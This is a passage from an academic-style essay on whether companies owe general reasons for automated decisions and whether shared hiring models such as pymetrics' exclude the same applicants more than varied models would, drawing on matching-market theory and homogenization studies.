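Philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that a formula could match every correct moral verdict without being a moral principle. It might be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and useless as an explanation. The numbers inside a large model are much like this, so a company that published them would have disclosed its rule without giving a reason for it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) makes a related distinction between inscrutable models, whose workings people can't follow, and nonintuitive models, which use patterns that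 make no sense to people. A model that rejects people for purple shoelaces and a square forehead would still be nonintuitive after its makers had explained exactly how it worked.

### Why a policy is easier to justify than a prediction

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, also suggests that people should generally justify and evaluate policies, not single actions, because nobody can properly check a probability against one event. If a lender predicts a 10% risk of default for each of 100 borrowers, the predictions are calibrated when ten of them default. Whether any one borrower defaults is weak evidence of how good the predictions were.

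Höltgen uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying it on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without it causes 3. If the probability of rain is *p*, carrying the umbrella causes 1 − *p* units on average, and leaving it at home causes 3*p*. Carrying it is therefore better whenever *p* is above one quarter. If the forecasts are calibrated, this cut-off is the best one over many days, even though some of the days you carry the umbrella will be dry. A lender can defend its own cut-off similarly by comparing the cost of a bad loan with the profit from a good one.

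Höltgen makes the suggestion as a general remark about acting on probabilities and says nothing about what companies owe to applicants. His account also helps explain why a policy that is good for a lender may not satisfy a borrower. A lender with calibrated predictions can tell how many borrowers will default but not which ones. That is enough for a lender with thousands of similar loans, which has no reason to care which good borrowers it turns away, though each borrower cares very much. Höltgen accepts that reasoning about totals is less reassuring for someone who faces only a few serious decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment. Most applicants for jobs or mortgages are closer to that position than to the lender's.

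### Who can ask for reasons

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argue for requiring reasons by comparing software with bureaucracy. Organisations rarely leave hiring, lending or university admissions to one person's whim. They have rules and procedures, which developed partly because individual officials were inconsistent and prejudiced. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, adds that organisations ask officials for reasons precisely because nobody can see into their heads. A company that replaces such a procedure with software therefore can't justify dropping the safeguards by saying, as defenders of machine learning often do, that people can't fully explain their decisions either.

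Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a rule can be arbitrary even if the decision-maker applies it consistently. A coach who always picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is choosing arbitrarily, and software could apply the same rule to every runner in the country.

In their view, someone who makes high-stakes decisions about other people shows them respect partly by justifying the method, and private companies have this duty too. A company would have to explain how the outcome its model predicts relates to goals that everyone involved can accept, check the accuracy of the system it actually uses, and give people some way to change the result.

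This comes close to requiring a general justification, but it depends on the stakes, not on how many people the company judges. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that the chance to apply elsewhere may do little to reduce the burden, so a single employer with an unusual model would also owe applicants a justification. They bring in scale by remarking that a firm needs more legitimacy the more power it has. That is partly advice to firms, since people tend to resist a powerful company they regard as illegitimate.

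The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives scale a bigger role, though perhaps without meaning to. In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), she bases this right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly a person's ability to understand decisions about her and act on her own behalf. If the police arrest a man under a law he doesn't know and don't tell him the charge, he can't appeal, and he couldn't have known how to avoid arrest. Vredenburgh argues that people in hierarchical institutions they have not freely joined have a right to two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation tells them how the institution's rules led to the result. A normative explanation, which is very close to a general justification, tells them what is supposed to justify those rules.

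An applicant can ignore any one employer, so it is doubtful that Vredenburgh's right covers ordinary hiring. But most people have to earn a living, and if all ten employers in a field use one model, an applicant in that field can't avoid it. The more employers share a model, the more those employers together resemble an institution that people have not chosen. This is the best reason to think that scale changes what deciders owe, though extending Vredenburgh's argument to shared models is again a reconstruction.

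Lazar similarly argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about the power that governs them and challenge it. Opaque software may make that impossible.

Vredenburgh thinks that the burden of protecting people's interest in explanation is tolerable. A company has to work out the justification for a rule only once, however many people the rule covers, whereas the work of hearing individual appeals grows with the number of applicants.

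A particularist could still ask why the reason must be general if the company can give each applicant the reasons in her own case. The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks people can hold one another to account only through principles they can state publicly. Particularists answer that people can also do this by discussing the particular case. That is plausible for a recruiter and an applicant who can talk to each other. But a company that screens a million people does not discuss their cases with them, and its model used only the inputs its designers chose beforehand. Software could write each person a letter, but the letter would give the real reasons only if those reasons had produced the score. Particularists trust judges who look closely at each case, so their view does not help a company whose model did not look closely. The argument for general reasons can therefore succeed even if particularism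 is true.

### A well-justified rule can still exclude the same people

Suppose all ten accountancy firms publish the rule against hiring people who have been out of practice for more than two years. A woman who spent three years nursing her father will know why they all rejected her, but she will be no closer to a job. In Creel and Hellman's view, the main problem remains.

Supporters of general reasons can reply that the reason must hold for her too, and that the cost of retraining may not be enough to justify shutting someone out of accountancy. But no single firm shuts her out of accountancy. Each firm defends only its own rule, and a modest saving may well be enough to justify one firm in turning her down. That justification covers every applicant to the firm but leaves out what other firms do.

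Firms could face the harder question of whether the rule would still be justified if every employer used it. This resembles Kant's test of whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Answering it would require considering repeated exclusion, but a firm often doesn't know what its rivals use and can't make them change. The question is better suited to a regulator or to a vendor that supplies much of the market.

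Asking for better reasons might even make exclusion worse. An employer that has to defend its rule in public would have an incentive to copy one that had already survived a challenge, and employers might then converge on the same few rules. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, better justification could sometimes mean less variety.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A company may also describe its model wrongly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of software that learns to mark essays by imitating teachers. Good essays tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, so a model could match the teachers' marks fairly well by rewarding long words. The school might sincerely tell students that the software rewards good writing, even though it doesn't check whether an essay is true or makes sense.

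Simpler software can also depart from the policy it is meant to carry out. Programmers make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, or make their own choices where the policy is vague. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years, based on evidence from flawed software.

A false explanation can be worse than none if people believe it. But once a company has stated a principle, other people can test whether the company follows it. If the makers of a video interview tool claim to assess only what candidates say and how they say it, a tester can add a bookshelf to the picture and see whether the score changes. If the makers had claimed nothing, it would be harder to show that the tool had failed.

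Such tests require access, which companies often refuse. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor of automated hiring tools has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance, although many advertise that they have passed audits for bias. A duty to state reasons would do little good unless companies also had to allow tests.

A company could avoid the problem by writing its rules by hand and using software only to apply them. The rules would then be known, but they might be less accurate, especially for jobs where nobody can say beforehand what makes a good employee.

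The company might prefer to keep its learned model and offer the model's accuracy as its reason, which is general but may not be good. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine that the only sneaker supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and that runners with bigger feet are faster. A coach who chose the runners in blue would reliably get a fast team. But the method would fail as soon as the supplier changed its colours, and the coach might not know why it had ever worked. Some scholars therefore want decision-makers to use only features that affect the outcome. That would rule out many useful predictors, such as good references, which don't make anyone better at the job. It would be more practical to ask companies to say what has to remain true for their predictions to hold, and to keep checking that it does.

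### Cases that a rule does not foresee

The objection closest to particularism is that general rules miss what is special about a case. For example, one automated system for assessing sick people for state-funded care used a form with a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee.

Narayanan gives another example from Facebook. Viana Ferguson, a content moderator, saw a photograph of a white family with a Black child, captioned "a home is not a home ...". She could not persuade her manager to remove the post, apparently because the rules did not cover insults that depended on combining a picture with a caption. The company had a policy against dehumanising speech, and almost anyone could see that the post was an example of it.

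These are good reasons for giving someone the authority to depart from a rule. They are weaker reasons against general justification, because a model whose makers offer no justification will miss unusual cases too. Strandburg points out that when people cannot understand a model, they find it harder to tell whether its criteria will work in unusual cases. In the care example, the question about feet was meant to find out how much help people needed, and anyone who knew that could see it had failed.

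However, human reviewers with discretion will bring back some of the inconsistency that software removed, and confident people with time to spare are the most likely to ask for a review. Narayanan also notes that companies resist procedures that involve human staff because saving on staff was a main reason for automating. But applicants can often supply the missing fact easily, so a company that gives them no chance to do so is hard to defend.

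Some organisations may be unable to state their aims at all. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose, and find out what they value only by choosing between actual policies. If he was right, a justification a company writes before it builds a model may be partly invented. Narayanan thinks this is a serious problem for automated decisions, because designers have to tell the software what to aim for. He suggests that people may have to work out the goals while they build and test the model. The argument for general reasons allows this, as long as the company has a justification by the time it starts rejecting people.

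### How far the demand extends

Not every automated decision needs a theory of justice behind it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough. For a fishing licence, the stakes are low enough that an explanation is not really essential, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person fairly soon.

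Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Their criticism has less force against a duty to have a good justification for the rule itself. A rejected applicant may have no use for a technical account of the model, but a regulator, a journalist or the employer's own staff might use one to find a mistake that affects thousands of people. Strandburg similarly argues that explanations matter as much for designing a system as for the people it judges.

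### What people gain from general reasons

Requiring a company or agency to state what its model is for may reveal a bad aim. One health-care algorithm chose patients for an extra-care programme by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they tended to cost less than white patients who were equally ill. The usual explanation is that the developers thought cost was a good measure of need. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the health system may have wanted to save money, in which case a better measure of need would not have served its purpose. People can argue about the aim only because the developers had to choose something definite to predict.

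Institutions can leave their aims unstated more easily when they use traditional rules than when they use predictive models. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households struggling with especially high rents. The authorities may have had a good reason, but they rarely stated one. If they had built a predictive model, they would have had to decide openly what the housing assistance was meant to achieve.

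General reasons also help people contest mistakes, such as a false record of bankruptcy. But a borrower who spots the mistake still needs someone to tell, and an online form may have no place for her correction. According to Narayanan, Dutch authorities used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Such systems often rely on faulty data and allow no appeal.

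Finally, people who know a rule can see what to change, though how much this helps depends on the rule and the person. If a lender counts an applicant's neighbourhood against her, she might improve her chances by moving, but only if she can afford to. Employers reasonably worry that applicants who know the rules will "game" them, for example by collecting certificates that do not make them better at the job. But a rule is easy to game mainly when it measures something other than the ability the employer wants, so gaming may be a sign that the employer needs a better rule.

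All these benefits are greater when many employers share a model. An applicant who learns why one employer rejected her also learns why the others did, and if the vendor corrects an error in the model, every employer will stop making it. Once Kyle Behm knew which test he had failed, his father could file complaints against seven companies. A Williams graduate whom the same model rejects everywhere would gain less, because she could complain that the rule makes no sense but could not change where she went to college.

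## The view that a shared model excludes no more people than a variety of models

If employers used different models, a Williams graduate whom one model misjudged would have a better chance of finding work. But unless the variety also created jobs, someone else would then go without a job. Hedden and Raghavan, a philosopher and a computer scientist at MIT, base their defence of shared models on this point. They consider several versions of the complaint about exclusion and find none convincing.

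### Counting the jobs

The point is credited to *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), a mathematical study of how applicants and employers pair up. If the number of jobs is fixed and employers fill them all, the number of people without work is the number of applicants minus the number of jobs, however employers rank the applicants.

When one firm rejects an applicant, another firm using the same model may still hire that person, because firms compete for the people at the top of the list. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, a second firm with the same ranking will take the runner-up, whom the first firm turned down. Firms continue down the list until they have filled their posts.

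In the earlier example, each of the ten employers had enough jobs for everyone who cleared its cut-off. Suppose instead that each has 90,000 jobs, or 900,000 in all, for the same million applicants. For simplicity, suppose also that the applicants are equally good and the employers equally popular.

With a shared model, each employer makes offers to the same 900,000 people, who choose the employer they like best. If the employers judged independently and each still accepted nine in ten, almost everybody would have an offer and there would be too few jobs. Each employer would have to raise its cut-off until it turned away about 79% of applicants. Since 0.794 to the tenth power is 0.1, a tenth of the applicants would be rejected by all ten employers.

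| | Ten independent judgements | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants each employer turns away | about 79% | 10% |
| Applicants who get their first choice | about 206,000 | 900,000 |
| Applicants with no job | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Peng and Garg prove that, in general in their model, cut-offs are lower and more people get their first choice when firms share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan add that people with several offers may be able to bargain for better pay, though most of the research on this concerns people who already have a job.

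The original result returns if firms hire everyone above a set score, whatever model they use. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this assumes there are more jobs when models vary, and that without evidence nobody should expect variety to lower unemployment much. That seems right for most hiring, since a firm that needs 50 drivers does not hire 80 just because 80 passed the test. Peng and Garg mention that the quality of a firm's hires might affect how many jobs it can offer later, but they do not model this.

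A shared model can change who is left without work even if the number of people stays the same. In Peng and Garg's model, a shared ranking makes well-qualified applicants more likely to end up without a job, because a single model may overlook them. Wrongful exclusions can therefore rise even when total exclusions don't. Hedden and Raghavan treat this as an objection about accuracy and take it more seriously than the objection about exclusion. But Creel and Hellman's typical victim is a qualified person whom the model misjudges, so the two objections are closer than Hedden and Raghavan's distinction suggests.

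### Three candidates and two firms

A much smaller example shows why intuition goes wrong. Candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first and Firm 2 chooses from whoever is left, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model. Nothing is known about the candidates or the AI models, so every ranking is equally likely.

There are six ways to rank three people. If the firms share a ranking, C misses out when she comes last, which happens in two of the six (A-B-C and B-A-C).

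If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs, and C can miss out in two ways:

- Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers B to C (three rankings), which gives six pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers A to C (three rankings), which gives another six.

That makes 12 of 36, so C's risk is one third in both cases.

With separate rankings, C gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so her chance of missing out is one in three, the same as with a shared ranking. The chance that both firms rank her last falls from one in three to one in nine, or 4 of the 36 pairs. In the other eight pairs, she gets no job although at least one firm ranks someone else last. She is second on both lists in two of these. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-C-B and Firm 2 ranks them B-C-A, each firm gets its favourite and nobody hires C.

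The odds change if C learns that Firm 1's model ranks her last. If Firm 2 uses the same model, she is certain to miss out, but if it uses its own, her risk is only one half. She has good reason to want variety, but A and B have reason to oppose it, because half the time one of them would miss out in her place. So in this case variety fails the condition in Creel's contractualist argument, because it only moves the exclusion to someone else.

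### Whether a whole group could miss out

A shared model would be especially worrying if it made it more likely that everyone of a certain race or sex would go without work. Hedden and Raghavan imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. Under a shared model, a group of ten gets no jobs only if the model ranks all ten at the bottom. With 90 different models, the group can get no jobs even if no model ranks them at the bottom, because a candidate whom every model ranks second can still miss out if each firm has a different favourite. Assuming that all 90 models would have to rank the group at the bottom, and that its exclusion is therefore far less likely, repeats the earlier mistake.

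If the rankings are random, every set of ten candidates is equally likely to be the set left without jobs. The chance for any particular set is about one in 17 trillion, whether there is one model or 90.

Real rankings are not random, and whether a shared model is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on how they differ from random ones. If every available model is so biased that it puts all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared model is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture of models biased against different groups might not. If no model is that biased, a shared model cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan think neither assumption is obviously more realistic.

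This is a fair reply to the claim that shared models always make group exclusion more likely. But losing every job is an extreme test, since discrimination usually means a group gets fewer jobs than it should. Peng and Garg say that their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias that a shared model might spread.

A group can also lose out when the number of jobs stays the same. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study what happens when deciders agree more about one group than about another. Suppose that two employers each make offers to the top half of each of two equally large groups. They score the first group with a shared model, so half of that group gets two offers and half gets none. They judge the second group independently, so only a quarter of it gets none. Each employer makes offers to the same share of both groups,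 but people in the first group are twice as likely to get none.

This could happen in American college admissions, where some students submit a standardised test score and others do not. Colleges will tend to agree more about the students whose scores they can all see. A regulator who checked each college separately would find nothing wrong.

The harm in this example comes from uneven sharing. If the two employers used the shared model for everybody, or if they judged everybody independently, their cut-offs would move until three eighths of each group missed out. Castera and colleagues therefore give a reason to worry about a market in which only some people face a shared model, which is probably the usual situation, but they don't show that complete sharing is worse for any group.

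### Whether discrimination is easier to find in one model

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared model may even help disadvantaged groups, because it makes discrimination easier to detect and remove. An investigator can trace the results back to a single ranking if every firm uses it, whereas if firms use many rankings, who gets a job depends on all of them and on the order in which firms hire.

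The pymetrics records give this claim some support. Across all positions, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators may investigate when this ratio is below 0.8. The company's own researchers had earlier published similar pooled figures, which gave no cause for concern. But when Bommasani and colleagues (2026) examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could detect this because a single company held comparable records for 156 employers.

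They could also find this out only because that company agreed to give them access. Bommasani and colleagues know of no workable way to get such data from other vendors, and worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share it. A dominant vendor gives investigators one place to look, but it can refuse them access. The benefit Hedden and Raghavan describe therefore depends on a right of access that researchers mostly lack. That benefit would also do little for the Williams graduate, since a search for differences between races or sexes would not find her case.

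### The same people year after year

The number of people out of work in any one year doesn't measure how long each of them stays out of work. Suppose 100,000 people in a million are out of work each year for five years. If the employers share a ranking that never changes, the same 100,000 people will be out of work all five years. If those people were instead chosen at random each year, only about ten would be out of work all five years.

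Hedden and Raghavan consider a simple version of this worry, in which every job lasts a year and then everyone applies again. They accept that varied models add one way for the person who misses out to change from year to year. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and Firm 2 ranks them A-C-B, then B misses out when Firm 1 hires first and C misses out when Firm 2 does. The order of hiring could differ each year even if the rankings stayed the same.

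But they argue that any sensible model would change its rankings to reflect recent work and new qualifications. A change in a shared ranking also has a more reliable effect, because when somebody new comes last, that person misses out instead. With separate rankings, the same person can miss out even if both firms reverse their rankings. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and Firm 2 ranks them C-B-A, so A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, Firm 1 hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B misses out again.

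The example is correct, but it depends on a neat reversal that would rarely happen. The appeal to recent work is more doubtful, because people who weren't hired last year have no recent work. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that a long spell of unemployment makes later interviews less likely. A model that uses recent employment will respond to change, as Hedden and Raghavan want. But for people without jobs the change is mostly for the worse, so an early mistake could have lasting effects.

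Varied models would not necessarily prevent this, since all of them might mark people down for being unemployed. Variety would help only if some employers cared less about unemployment than others. Neither side has data that follow the same applicants through several years of hiring under both arrangements, so this version of the objection remains unresolved. It is still stronger than the objection about numbers, because pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed does not answer it.

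### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan also discuss two worries that they have heard in conversation but not seen in print. One is that a shared model leaves people unable to improve their prospects. After a rejection, an applicant can usually rewrite her application, practise for interviews and try another firm. If a central platform scores her once and sends that score to every firm, trying again won't help her.

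They reply that a shared model can reward effort by taking account of things like education. They also doubt that all the effort varied models reward is worth encouraging. In the ten-employer example with limited jobs, if the employers judged independently, someone who applied to all ten would have a 90% chance of a job, and someone who could manage only one application would have a 21% chance. Under a shared model, both would have a 90% chance. Peng and Garg show that extra applications raise a person's chances in this way only when models vary. People who send many applications are often wealthier. US colleges have charged up to $100 to apply, and students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared admissions form, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

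This is an advantage for people who can send only a few applications. But it also means that sending more will never help someone the model has misjudged, as Kyle Behm found.

The opposite worry is that a single model gives people too much reason to game it. Suppose a trick adds ten points to an applicant's score on one model and nothing on the others, while studying adds three points on every model. If employers all use the first model, the trick is worth more than studying. If they instead average the scores of ten models, the trick adds one point and studying still adds three.

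Every employer could share an ensemble that averages the scores, so gaming is an argument only against sharing a crude model. Separate models don't reliably discourage gaming either. An applicant needs only one job, so she might do best to learn the trick for one employer's model and gain ten points there.

Suppose, as another example, that half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half accept only the ACT, a rival test. A student with enough time or money can prepare for both and compete in two separate pools. If every college then accepts either test, most students gain, because they can pick the test that suits them and still apply anywhere. The student who would have prepared for both loses her advantage. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing changes whose effort is rewarded without clearly reducing what people can do for themselves, and the examples don't support a stronger conclusion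 in either direction.

### What it is worth to be considered by a person

Creel replies to the counting point that variety gives more applicants a chance, in the sense of reaching a human recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan reject her use of the word "chance". They say an applicant whom the software screens out had a chance while she was preparing her application, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the championship when the season began.

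Hedden and Raghavan accept that reaching a recruiter can be worth something on its own. It might lead to an interview, which is good practice, or give an applicant the confidence to continue. Some people may also think human consideration is valuable in itself, which would be a reason to give it to more applicants. But many applicants never learn that they got past the software, and Hedden and Raghavan think that considering more people does little good unless it changes who gets the jobs.

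They therefore set screening aside and study firms that hire entirely by algorithm. They reason that if sharing does little harm in that extreme case, it probably does little harm in milder ones. This step is weak because the difference that matters most to their argument is whether places are limited. A firm that hires by ranking takes a fixed number of people, while the pymetrics screen had no limit on how many could pass.

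Suppose a million people apply to ten employers whose software each rejects 41.8% of them, the average for pymetrics positions. If all ten use the same model, 418,000 people never reach a recruiter, compared with about 160 if the ten models are independent. Recruiters receive 5.82 million recommended applications either way, but with independent models those applications come from nearly everybody.

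Sharing a model can therefore greatly increase the number of people whom no human considers, even when it has no effect on the number without jobs. This matters little if recruiters look at each application for a few seconds and hire the people they would have hired anyway. But if they notice things the software missed, such as a good reason for a gap in employment, sharing a model affects who gets the jobs and whether they are the right people.

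### Posts that stay empty

The counting argument also assumes that firms fill their posts, but a shared ranking can prevent this through what economists call congestion. If each of ten firms can interview only one person, and all ten choose the person at the top of the ranking, at most one firm will hire anybody.

In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) work out how much harm congestion could do. In their model, an applicant's score is the probability that she will pass an interview, and every firm sees the same scores. Each firm can interview only a certain share of the applicants and makes an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers picks one at random.

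In a hypothetical example, two firms can each interview 200 of the same 1,000 applicants. The applicants' scores, which are their chances of passing an interview, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone who would pass at one firm would also pass at the other. If both firms interview the 200 applicants with the highest scores, about 180 pass, so the firms hire about 180 people between them. If they divide the top 400 instead, about 320 pass and get jobs.

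Neither firm would then gain by going back to its rival's candidates. A firm has a 60% chance of hiring someone with a score of 0.6 if it alone interviews her, but only a 50% chance of hiring even a perfect candidate if its rival interviews her too. Spreading out helps more when each firm can interview fewer people, and when each can interview very few, the total hired grows almost in proportion to the number of firms.

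But a firm does not know whom its rivals are interviewing, and would need a long time to find out from experience. Suppose 10% of interviews lead to a hire in one pool of applicants and 15% do in another. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm would have to interview 80 people from each pool to identify the better one 80% of the time, and 254 from each to identify it 95% of the time. They conclude that the platform supplying the scores would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

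Hedden and Raghavan mention congestion as a small caveat. It may matter more than that, because with congestion, firms that share a model do not necessarily fill as many jobs as firms that use different ones. But the large losses depend on assuming that hiring happens in a single round. A firm that fails to hire its first choices will normally go back to the list, and if firms can do this often enough, they will fill their posts. Baek and colleagues think real hiring lies somewhere between a single round and enough rounds to fill every post. They also take the shared model as given, so they do not measure how many more posts firms would fill with different models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares what self-interested firms achieve with the best possible outcome, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

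### Where places are limited and where they are not

The counting point holds when the number of places is fixed, deciders fill them all, and each person can take only one. Most ordinary jobs come close to meeting these conditions. Freelance work does not, because one designer can take contracts from several clients, and clients who share a ranking may all send their work to the same few people.

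| Decision | Does refusing one person leave a place for another? |
|---|---|
| A job the employer means to fill | Yes |
| A university place | Yes |
| Subsidised housing with a waiting list | Yes |
| A work visa with an annual quota | Yes, if enough people apply |
| A mortgage or business loan | Partly |
| Passing a screen that admits everyone above a set score | No |
| A benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies | No |
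| Keeping a social media account, or keeping a post online | No |
| A medical diagnosis | No |

Hedden and Raghavan count lending, at least roughly, among the limited cases. Lenders have limited money to lend, and a borrower can take on only so much debt. But a bank that finds too few acceptable borrowers can buy government bonds, so if a shared model wrongly labels some people as bad risks, the bank may make fewer loans. Lending therefore lies between the two kinds of case, and where it falls depends on how short of money lenders are.

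The original ten-employer example applies to decisions in the lower part of the table. Suppose ten online platforms each wrongly suspend one user in a thousand. If they share a model, 1,000 people in a million lose their accounts on all ten, whereas almost nobody does if the platforms' errors are independent. Suspending one person doesn't free an account for someone else, so the shared model increases the total number of people shut out of every platform.

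Hedden and Raghavan concede that film awards committees would honour fewer people if they shared a ranking, since nothing stops them all from choosing the same actor. They add that competition would limit this effect, because viewers would lose interest in a ceremony that always repeated the last one's results. They expect competition to play a similar role in drug development, where firms have little reason to pursue a compound that a rival will patent. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

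Competition does much less to protect someone who has lost an account or a benefit. A platform gains little by readmitting one user whom its rivals have also suspended, and a benefits office has no rivals.

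## Whether hiring records show the same people rejected more often than chance

Real employers fall somewhere between the two extremes in the ten-employer example. The best evidence of where they fall comes from pymetrics, whose models screened applicants for 156 employers. Its records show that more applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to than chance predicts, but not whether those rejections were mistakes.

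### Measuring homogenization

Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, both will reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of applicants. If 28% of applicants are actually rejected by both, something links the employers' decisions. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed dividing the observed rate by the rate expected under independence, which here gives 28 / 16 = 1.75.

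The highest possible ratio depends on how strict the employers are. Two employers who each reject 40% of people cannot have a ratio above 2.5, even if they use the same model, because at most 40% of people can be rejected by both. Two employers who each reject 2% could have a ratio of 50, although both would reject only one applicant in 50. It therefore helps to look at the difference as well, which is 12 percentage points in the first example.

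With more than two deciders, researchers can also compare the whole spread of results. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give a real case. Speech-recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google tried to identify 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, and got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of them wrong. If their errors were independent, the number of systems that failed on a recording would follow what statisticians call a Poisson-binomial distribution. It works like tossing several coins that each have a different chance of landing heads:

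| Systems that get a recording wrong | Calculation | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 × 0.741 × 0.528 | 30.6% |
| One | sum of the three ways one can fail | 46.6% |
| Two | sum of the three ways two can fail | 20.1% |
| All three | 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 | 2.7% |

In fact all three systems failed on 12.9% of the recordings, nearly five times the expected share.

Calculating the baseline for hiring records takes one more step, because applicants choose different positions. Researchers multiply the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then average the results across applicants. Someone who applied to positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants has a 6% chance of three rejections. For someone who applied to positions that reject 50%, 60% and 70%, the chance is 21%. If these were the only two applicants, the baseline would be 13.5%.

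The baseline does not account for some cases being harder than others. Toups and colleagues left this out on purpose, because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. Leaving it out is reasonable for describing how often failures coincide, but it matters a great deal for explaining why they do.

### Tests before the hiring records

The 2022 experiments on training data compared models trained on the same people's records with models that were each trained on a separate sample from the same source. The models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though in some runs there was no difference or they did so less often.

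Bommasani and colleagues trained models to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. Surprisingly, the models without CLIP failed the same people more often, although they had no foundation model in common. The researchers suggest that these models all learned the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected against them. If so, sharing a narrow dataset can make models' errors overlap more than sharing a foundation model does.

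Toups and colleagues then looked at software already on sale. They used 11 sets of test data, covering speech, written reviews and facial expressions, and compared three companies' systems on each. In all 11, the three systems all failed on the same example more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Improving the systems did little to reduce the errors they shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's software for judging whether a review is positive became more accurate on one data set. It corrected 78 errors on reviews that both its rivals also got wrong, but made 78 new errors of the same kind. Across all the data sets, 27% of the errors a company could have corrected were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, but such cases made up only about 10% of the errors it did correct. Every vendor in a sector could therefore become more accurate while all of them kept misjudging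 the same people.

Every failure in these tests was a mistake, because a recording of someone saying "seven" has a right answer. A hiring rejection is harder to judge, because the applicant may or may not have been right for the job.

### The pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The jobs were mostly white-collar, though about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving materials. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

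Pymetrics uses the cut-off of 0.5 in its own published research, but its clients used the scores in different ways, and some saw applicants sorted into five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research on jobs that attract fewer applications, where recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking. A low score may therefore not have ruled applicants out of less popular jobs.

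Most of the applicants (84%) applied only once, so their records can't show repeated rejection. Of the rest, 35,712 applied to exactly four positions, and the models rejected 10% of them at all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them at all ten.

Chance alone would produce lower figures. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, which is the average rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. If every position rejected half, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated their chance baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to. At every number of applications, they found more people rejected everywhere than this baseline predicts.

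The result for ten positions is more striking, but 4% of 522 is only about 21 people. The result for four positions involves about 3,600 people and is much less likely to be due to chance. Together, the figures suggest that applying to more positions helps only a little. Between four and ten applications, the share of people rejected everywhere fell by about 14% for each extra application. If decisions were independent and each position rejected half of its applicants, each extra application would halve that share.

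Identical models explain little of the excess in repeated rejections. The 42 models that screened applicants at more than one company linked 142 pairs of employers, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the excess must come from different models that rejected the same people. This is unsurprising because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused applicants' results, so similar models often used exactly the same game results to assess an applicant.

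### What if they had applied elsewhere?

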